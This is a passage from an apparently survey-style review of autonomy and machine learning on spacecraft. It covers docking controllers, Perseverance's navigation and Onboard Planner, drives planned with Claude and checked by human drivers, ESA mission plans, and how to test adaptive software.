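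The comparison also favoured the network because a linear quadratic regulator cannot represent limits such as the edge of a cone, so it is unsurprising that the regulator broke some. Other conventional methods, such as model predictive control, plan several steps ahead and take such limits into account. Comparing the network with one of these methods, or with a regulator followed by a safety filter, would better test whether docking needs a learned controller.

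Stanford University's study takes a different approach. Eddy, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, trained a world model, a network that predicts what a craft's sensors will report after a given command. A conventional planner then uses it to steer a capsule to the space station:

1. The network turns recent camera pictures, measurements and commands into a compact description of the situation.
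2. The planner proposes many sequences of thrusts and torques.
3. The network predicts what would follow from each. It can make several predictions for the same commands, and the differences between them show how uncertain it is.
4. The planner favours the sequences that bring the capsule towards the docking port without entering forbidden zones, then plans again as new measurements arrive.

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a network which command to give for a particular kind of task. A world model instead learns how the craft behaves, so a planner can use it for a new goal. This seems to help with unfamiliar goals. Across the station's eight ports, the capsule docked in 53% of attempts with the world model, compared with 29% with networks trained by reinforcement learning. At ports missing from the training data, the rates were 40% and 17%. Eddy and colleagues did not compare the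 world model with the conventional systems that crew and cargo vehicles already use to dock with the station.

The software also monitored the model's uncertainty, which rose when the camera showed a docked vehicle that had not appeared in training. This let the software correctly distinguish such approaches from ordinary ones 98% of the time. If the false-alarm rate were 2%, the capsule would needlessly break off one normal approach in 50, which might be acceptable if the capsule could back away and try again. A missed warning would be more serious, although an unfamiliar vehicle at another port is not necessarily dangerous.

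For both studies, how the failed attempts ended matters as much as how many there were. If every failure of Arora and colleagues' network left the craft waiting safely nearby, and a second attempt were independent of the first, the network would succeed within two attempts about 95% of the time. Any failure that was a collision would rule out a second attempt.

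## Autonomy on exploratory science spacecraft, 2021 to 2026

Spacecraft that explore other worlds will probably be the last to be controlled by learned programs. Usually only one of each is built, and it can cost billions of dollars. A team can often reset a CubeSat and try again after a failed test, but a lander on an unvisited moon gets one attempt, on ground that nobody has seen up close. A replacement could take more than a decade to build and fly.

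These craft may also need autonomy most. For example, Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its ice, turns once every 85 hours, so a battery-powered lander that communicates directly with Earth would lose contact for about 42 hours at a time. If its drill jammed at the start of a gap, waiting for instructions would use up about 9% of a 20-day battery life. Even during contact, a radio signal takes about 70 to 105 minutes to travel to Earth and back.

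Safe mode helps little here, because heaters keep draining the battery while the lander waits. Hobbs and colleagues similarly prefer runtime assurance because safe mode can protect a craft by effectively stopping its mission. The lander does not need machine learning to deal with a jam, since engineers can write rules for raising the drill, trying again and moving to another spot. Learning might help if the ice behaved in a way that no rule covered.

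### Navigation without the ground

Six missions have navigated for themselves during part of a flight, according to NASA's *Report of the Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Relevance Assessment Team (ANDRAT)* (2024). Five did so only for minutes or hours, when commands from Earth would have come too late. DART, for example, steered itself into the asteroid moon Dimorphos. The sixth, Deep Space 1, navigated for itself for several months of its cruise, using a program separate from Remote Agent. All six used camera images and conventional calculations, not a trained network.

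The report grades navigation from level 0, where ground controllers do everything, to level 6, where the craft learns and adapts. Nobody has fully demonstrated level 3, in which a craft makes simple decisions through most of a mission and ground controllers take over when something unexpected happens. In particular, no spacecraft has moved from one phase to the next, such as from cruise to approach, while navigating entirely on its own.

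Amini and colleagues blamed institutional culture for the slow adoption of autonomy. NASA's team points more specifically to reviewers of mission proposals, who put great weight on whether a technique has flown before. Ground navigation has worked for over 50 years, so a mission that proposes something newer looks riskier and is less likely to win funding, and the newer technique remains unproven. Individual missions also won't pay to test onboard navigation if ground navigation can meet their needs. The team recommends a separate demonstration flight from low Earth orbit to the Moon, using simple onboard decisions at level 3.

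### How Perseverance found a safe place to land

The Perseverance rover landed in Jezero crater on Mars on 18 February 2021, among cliffs, boulders and dunes. Its estimated position could be wrong by about 3 km when it opened its parachute. Terrain-relative navigation, which compares pictures of the ground with a stored map, reduced the error to tens of metres:

1. Before the landing, engineers made a map from orbital pictures and marked the hazards on it.
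2. As the rover descended on its parachute, a camera photographed the ground below.
3. The computer matched small patches of the pictures to the map, allowing for the craft's estimated height and tilt.
4. It rejected matches that disagreed with the others and combined the rest with measurements of the craft's motion.
5. It chose the safest spot within reach, and the descent stage used its rockets to fly there.

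Suppose the craft is 2 km up and each pixel covers 4 m of ground. If the landmarks all appear 50 pixels further east than expected, the craft is about 200 m west of its estimated position. But a 1° error in the estimated tilt would also shift the view, by about 35 m. The software therefore uses many landmarks to work out position and orientation together.

Engineers wrote this system's image matching, landing-spot selection and guidance by hand instead of training a controller, so they could test each part against a stated requirement. JPL engineers estimated that terrain-relative navigation raised the chance of a safe landing in Jezero from 80–85% to about 99%. The evidence for that estimate came almost entirely from simulations and tests on Earth. A single landing can hardly test it, since after one success the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 95%.

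The method also needs a good map, which may not exist for an unvisited moon. When the OSIRIS-REx probe reached the asteroid Bennu, the surface was much rockier than expected. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mission team abandoned its laser-based navigation as too risky and used an experimental image-based method instead. The team had nearly two years at Bennu to map it and prepare. A lander that had to descend soon after arrival would not have that time.

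### Driving on familiar and unfamiliar ground

By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven over 45 km, a record for any vehicle on another world, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). The rover builds a map of the ground ahead from pairs of pictures and steers around obstacles. It measures its movement by visual odometry, which tracks features from one picture to the next.

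Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, state that over 90% of this driving was autonomous. But they also report that the rover drove 75% of the first 42.3 km in the mode that avoids obstacles and 23% in the mode that only follows a path sent from Earth. The higher figure may include drives on which the rover mapped the ground but was not allowed to change course.

Visual odometry worked 99.83% of the time, but 34 of its roughly 81 failures happened on one 75-metre stretch with almost no visible features. Per metre, it failed about 400 times as often there as elsewhere, which would have been hard to predict from an average over 42 km. For the next drive, engineers turned off the usual protection and required a successful measurement only once every 20 m, because the ground was firm and the rover could free itself after spinning its wheels for that distance.

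Sand caused similar trouble. A hill that looked easy had much looser soil than the team expected, and many drives stopped early until the drivers found a rockier route. On another slope, the wheels slipped by over 94%, and the scientists chose to go elsewhere. In both cases, people on Earth decided how to adapt. The rover could wait for them because it moves slowly and can stop safely almost anywhere.

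In February 2026, Perseverance also began finding its position on an orbital map, much as it had during the landing. The program runs on a commercial processor previously used for the mission's helicopter. Engineers had found at least 46 unreliable bits in the processor's memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts an answer only if two runs agree. In the first full test, one run failed and the next two gave identical results. A neural network on the same processor would need a similar check, but repeating a calculation protects only against memory faults.

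### The Onboard Planner

For more than two years after landing, Perseverance carried out its activities at times fixed by people on Earth. They could not predict exactly how long an activity would take or how cold the rover would be, so they allowed extra time and energy. When an activity finished early, the rover often sat idle until the next one was due. JPL started work on a solution in 2016, after data from Curiosity showed the same waste. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes the result, the Onboard Planner.

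Operators now send a list of activities, specifying when each may happen, how long it could take and what resources it needs. The Onboard Planner schedules the activities in list order. It never moves an activity it has already placed during the same calculation, whereas Remote Agent's planner could undo an earlier choice that caused a conflict. This saves computing time on a slow processor, but one activity may take the only slot that a later one could use, so operators have to think about the order of the list.

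The rover makes a new schedule when a plan begins, when it wakes up, and about once an hour while awake. It also does so when an activity fails or finishes much earlier or later than expected. For example, suppose it is due to photograph a rock from 10:00 to 10:40 and begin driving at 11:00, and that the drive must start by noon:

| What happens | How the schedule can change |
|---|---|
| The photography finishes at 10:20 | The drive moves forward, if the motors can be warm in time |
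| The photography is still running at 11:00 | The drive moves back, and a cutoff ends the photography in time for a start by noon |
| The photography fails at 10:10 | The planner schedules the remaining activities again, and the drive can start early if it does not depend on the photographs |

The cutoff matters because a flexible schedule, unlike a fixed one, could let several small delays add up and push the drive past its deadline. Operators have to decide in advance which activities to cut short.

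Heating complicates the schedule because motors and instruments have to be warm before use, and warming them takes longer in the cold morning. Two activities that use the same heated parts can share one warm-up if they happen close together. The rover also uses more power while awake than its power source supplies, so it has to nap during the day. The planner schedules the heating and the naps along with the activities.

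The planner uses search and scheduling, not machine learning. Engineers wrote its rules, and it does not change them based on experience. Articles that call it AI use the term in its older, broader sense, which includes planning software. Because the rules were hand-written, engineers could prove that every calculation would end. One heating calculation worked by repeatedly improving a guess, so they replaced it with a lookup table that always takes the same time.

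JPL considered a small learned component for the planner. The rover keeps working while the planner calculates, so activities due to start soon have to stay fixed. Engineers fitted a model to past calculations to predict how long the next one would take, so that the rover could fix less of its schedule when the calculation was likely to be short. They decided the gain was not worth the extra code and testing, and used a constant period instead.

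### From test campaign to daily use

Testing was difficult because each time the rover rescheduled, the rest of its day could change. If a rover reschedules 16 times a day, even two possible outcomes each time give 65,536 possible days. The team could not test them all, so from October 2021 it concentrated on testing individual abilities, such as warming a motor in time. It also converted plans that had already run on Mars into tests for the new software.

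The team then moved gradually towards full use:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | Tests of whole days on a copy of the rover on Earth |
| February to May 2023 | Weekly practice sessions with scientists |
| May to July 2023 | Three short trials of basic abilities on Mars |
| August 2023 | Final rehearsal on the copy |
| 5 October 2023 | Routine use on Mars begins |

More than 150 staff completed a training course of over 10 hours before routine use of the planner began. Perseverance's primary mission had ended that January, so routine use began in the extended mission, which is consistent with the staged path. The planner controls much more than AEGIS, which was introduced on the rover during the primary mission but only selects targets.

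By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans, and no fault had forced the mission back to fixed schedules. If each plan counts as an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such faults is about 0.8% per plan. There were smaller problems, but very few, according to Chien. In a later talk, also titled *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had completed over 400 plans and 12,000 activities in more than 700 Martian days. It revised the schedule 16 times a day on average.

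The benefits are harder to measure. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that idle time fell significantly. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that scientific productivity rose by more than 10%. An earlier, informal analysis covered optional activities, which the rover carries out only if it has time and energy left. Over more than 300 Martian days, 96% of them succeeded, adding about 7.7% to the activities that operators had directly requested. The high success rate suggests that operators could have requested more activities.

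Some observations may also have improved. SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic material, works best within a certain temperature range, but under fixed schedules the rover often overheated it as a precaution. On a warm day, the planner can start heating SHERLOC later and begin the observation as soon as it is ready.

The planner is the best evidence so far that a major science craft can use onboard autonomy every day. It does not show that a craft could use a trained network the same way, and the omitted model is a reason to expect more resistance to such a network. The evidence is also limited because the planner runs on a rover that can usually stop and wait for help.

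### Drives planned with Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes planned by Claude, a family of AI models from Anthropic trained on large amounts of text and images. Claude ran on Earth and did not control the rover. It chose waypoints, the places where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Human drivers usually set these no more than 100 m apart.

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* together describe the process:

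1. Engineers gave Claude data and guidance from years of driving the rover, along with orbital pictures and measurements of the ground's slope.
2. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a route from ten-metre segments, then reviewed and revised it.
3. Claude wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.
4. Engineers ran the commands through a simulator, checking over 500,000 variables.
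5. Rover drivers reviewed the route and made small changes before sending it to Mars.

The drives covered 210 m and 246 m. JPL announced that the AI made the route "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic reports that people corrected it. In one narrow corridor, the rover's pictures showed sand ripples on both sides more clearly than the orbital pictures did. Claude had not seen the rover's pictures, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely. The correction was small, but sand is a serious hazard. The Spirit rover drove into soft sand in 2009 and never got out.

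This was the ground-advice stage of the staged path, applied to a very valuable craft. The learned model proposed a route, and the simulator, the drivers and the rover's hand-written obstacle avoidance all guarded against a bad one. The two successful drives are therefore better evidence about the whole process than about Claude. Even if every correction had been unnecessary, two successes would leave a 95% upper confidence bound of 78% on the failure rate.

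A better measure would be how many corrections the drivers make over many routes and how serious the errors would have been if left uncorrected. JPL could compare this with how often one driver corrects another's route. The engineers estimate that Claude could halve route-planning time, but the saving will be smaller if drivers keep checking every route as carefully as the first.

### Where ESA expects to need autonomy

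In May 2026, Massimo Casasco, who heads ESA's section for GNC system design, surveyed the agency's plans in a conference talk. Casasco (2026), in *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA*, links the need for autonomy to particular missions:

| Mission | Destination | Work for the onboard software | Why the ground cannot easily do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hera | The asteroid Didymos and its moon Dimorphos | Point instruments and correct planned engine firings | The position relative to the asteroids is uncertain |
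| Ramses | The asteroid Apophis | Navigate nearby, starting about a week after arrival | Engine firings come too often |
| Comet Interceptor | A comet | Track the comet and point instruments during a flyby | The encounter is too short |
| EnVision | Venus | Lower the orbit by repeatedly skimming the atmosphere | Planning each pass takes a lot of work |
| Argonaut | The Moon | Find its position and avoid hazards while landing | The descent is too fast |
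| A future Enceladus mission | A moon of Saturn | Navigate by camera and land | The surface is poorly known and signals take too long |

Ramses has the tightest schedule because it will reach Apophis shortly before the asteroid passes close to Earth. It will reuse and extend Hera's software. Studies suggest that EnVision could manage its passes for seven to nine days without help. Argonaut will begin with limited autonomy. It needs only a basic ability to divert to a safer spot, and more flexible decisions can come later.

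Most of this work does not involve learning. One of the talk's slides reads "AUTONOMY ≠ MACHINE LEARNING". Casasco recommends machine learning only where it outperforms existing methods, and then as part of a conventional system rather than a replacement for it. The most promising use is image processing. A network that ESA tested on the ground estimated a satellite's orientation from a single camera to within 1.5° and gave a valid answer more than 99% of the time in standard conditions. Unusual light or a cluttered background makes the task harder.

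ESA also proposes using machine learning for motion that equations describe poorly, such as fuel sloshing in a tank or air flowing around a lander. A conventional planner would predict the craft's motion several steps ahead, and a learned model would correct the prediction. The model should also output an estimate of its uncertainty, so that the planner can leave more room for error when the uncertainty is high. ESA's programme for 2026 to 2028 includes work on a version that learns during flight.

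Machine learning on spacecraft faces three problems: checking what a network will do, keeping the craft safe when the network is wrong, and finding enough training data. Casasco expects the car industry or civil aviation to solve the first problem before the space industry does. But cars and aircraft can collect millions of hours of experience on familiar roads and routes, and methods that depend on such records will be of little use on Enceladus.

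### Does deep space need learning?

Casasco's recommendations and Perseverance's record support hand-built autonomy. Engineers can check it, it has landed a rover and planned the rover's days, and it can refer unusual problems to ground controllers. Ono and colleagues argue that this approach depends on knowing the destination. NASA learned about Mars from 22 missions, each building on earlier ones. If every mission to Saturn's moons had to wait for the previous one to arrive, 22 ten-year cruises would take 220 years. Ono and colleagues instead propose sending one or a few very adaptable spacecraft, which would begin with simple tasks, such as taking pictures from orbit, and attempt harder ones as they learned about their surroundings.

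Examples from past missions show that surprises are common, but onboard learning would not always help. The heat probe on NASA's InSight lander could not dig deep enough, probably because the Martian soil held together less than expected, and nearly two years of effort by people on Earth did not fix the problem. Cassini flew through the icy plumes of Enceladus with instruments that could not analyse large organic molecules, a limitation that software could not fix. At the asteroid Bennu, the OSIRIS-REx team changed the navigation method from Earth. Onboard learning is needed only when the spacecraft has the right hardware, its existing software cannot solve the problem, and it cannot wait for people to find a solution.

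Curiosity's wheels come closer to meeting these conditions. JPL's *Risk-Aware Machine Learning for Resilient Space Exploration* reports that the rover slipped by up to 80% on gentle sandy slopes where a model based on tests on Earth predicted 10–20%. To move the rover 10 m, the wheels have to turn through 12.5 m at 20% slip and 50 m at 80%. Curiosity drove slowly enough for people to notice and respond, but a faster rover on a more distant world might get stuck before they could.

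A very simple rule could have adapted to this. Suppose the rover updates its expected slip s after each short drive, using the measured slip m:

s′ = s + ½(m − s)

Starting at 15%, three measurements of 80% would raise the estimate to 48%, 64% and then 72%. Engineers could let these updates raise the estimate but never lower it below the Earth-based value. A bad measurement might then make the rover avoid safe ground, but it could not make the rover take more risk than the original model would allow. The rover would learn from experience, and engineers could still check every possible result.

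Hand-written software can also choose between possibilities that engineers have foreseen. JPL tried this kind of planning in Alaska in 2022 for a possible Europa lander. Suppose the lander can drill at site A, where a sample would be worth 10 points, or at site B, where it would be worth 4. Site A is equally likely to have soft ice, where the drill works 90% of the time, or hard ice, where it works 10% of the time. At site B, the drill works 90% of the time. The expected values are

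- Site A: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- Site B: 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

so the lander should try A first. If the drill fails, the chance that A has soft ice falls from 50% to 10%. The chance that a second attempt there would work is then 18%, and its expected value is 1.8, so the lander should move to B.

The calculation adapts well whether the ice is soft or hard. If a hard crust covers loose powder, neither description fits, but the software will keep choosing between them. A learned model might find a better description from the drill's vibrations and temperature, or it might infer a wrong one from a handful of attempts. JPL judged that machine learning was not ready for critical tasks because it usually needs a lot of data, while a mission has to adapt quickly, and because what it learns on board may lead to risky behaviour that ground controllers cannot check beforehand.

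The disagreement is therefore about problems that nobody listed in advance and ground teams have no time to solve. For everything else, hand-written rules or small updates within fixed limits are easier to justify. Ono and colleagues accept that adaptability requires extra mass, power and design effort, and that a spacecraft needs it only where its surroundings are very uncertain. They would also keep fixed requirements wherever engineers can define them.

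### Checking a craft that changes

A spacecraft that adapts after launch may behave differently from the version engineers tested. Ono and colleagues propose testing it in many scenarios, each with a starting state, a change and the result the spacecraft should achieve. They assume that a spacecraft that copes with a wide enough range of scenarios will probably cope with related ones it has never encountered. They also suggest a scale of adaptivity, from tolerating small changes to taking on entirely new purposes, but have not yet defined its levels precisely.

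This assumption has the same weakness as the one behind staging. Engineers can vary only the simulated properties they have thought of, such as the strength of ice.

The Keck Institute for Space Studies at the California Institute of Technology devoted a symposium to this problem from 20 to 22 October 2026. The institute's *Too Distant, Too Uncertain, Too Unforgiving* sets out the aims. Specialists from space, cars and defence were to identify where testing and supervision from the ground fail, and to investigate "assurance as a system function", in which the craft would keep checking its own behaviour during the mission instead of relying only on approval before launch. The organisers also wanted a way to check the checking programs themselves, including those that update the craft's internal models.

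That last aim is the hardest because the proof of a monitor that learns may no longer apply after an update, whereas the proof of a conventional monitor stays valid when engineers retrain the network. A craft could keep a few rules that no update may change, such as a speed limit near the ground. But some rules depend on the surroundings. A landing speed that is safe on firm ice might be too fast on powder, and the craft might have to learn which surface it is approaching.

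An earlier Keck Institute for Space Studies workshop, in April 2026, had more immediate goals. The institute's *One-shot Outer Solar System Exploration with Adaptive Space Systems* lists a research plan and ideas for demonstration missions that could fly within five to ten years. Such a mission could test how a spacecraft updates its software and rejects a bad update. A flight to somewhere familiar, such as the Moon, would be less useful for testing how the spacecraft handles surprises.

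### What a learned function has to prove on another world

Tests near Earth can show that a network runs on its processor, that a monitor stops bad commands and that a backup takes over, but not that the network will respond sensibly to a place unlike any in its training data. To test that, a separate team could simulate moons with unusual ice, lighting or gravity, keep them secret from the developers, and run the finished software on them once. If it succeeded on all of 59 independent worlds, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be about 5%. The bound would cover only the kinds of world the second team could imagine, but the test would be harder than one using worlds the developers chose themselves.

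The software also has to detect when it has too little information and respond usefully. A rover loses a day to a false alarm, but a lander could miss its only safe moment to fire its engine. Engineers would need to count missed warnings and false alarms during simulated landings, including some with a failed sensor and some that the backup has to complete.

If the function learns during the mission, testing one set of weights is not enough. Engineers have to show either that every permitted update keeps the craft within safe limits, or that the craft can test an update and return to the old version. Shadow mode could help during a long stay in orbit, but it could not test the final seconds of a landing because the craft has no earlier experience of that ground.

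The function must also still work after years in space. Radiation and aging have much longer to damage a processor during a ten-year cruise than on most CubeSat missions. During the cruise, operators can check the memory, run stored test cases and compare the results with those from before launch. This would detect a damaged network, but not a camera whose view had changed in a way the test cases did not include.

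Finally, the learned function has to do better than hand-written software given the same sensors, computing power and development effort. The fairest comparison would be to run both on the secret worlds. If the learned version were better only on familiar worlds, the mission would have little reason to accept the extra difficulty of checking it.
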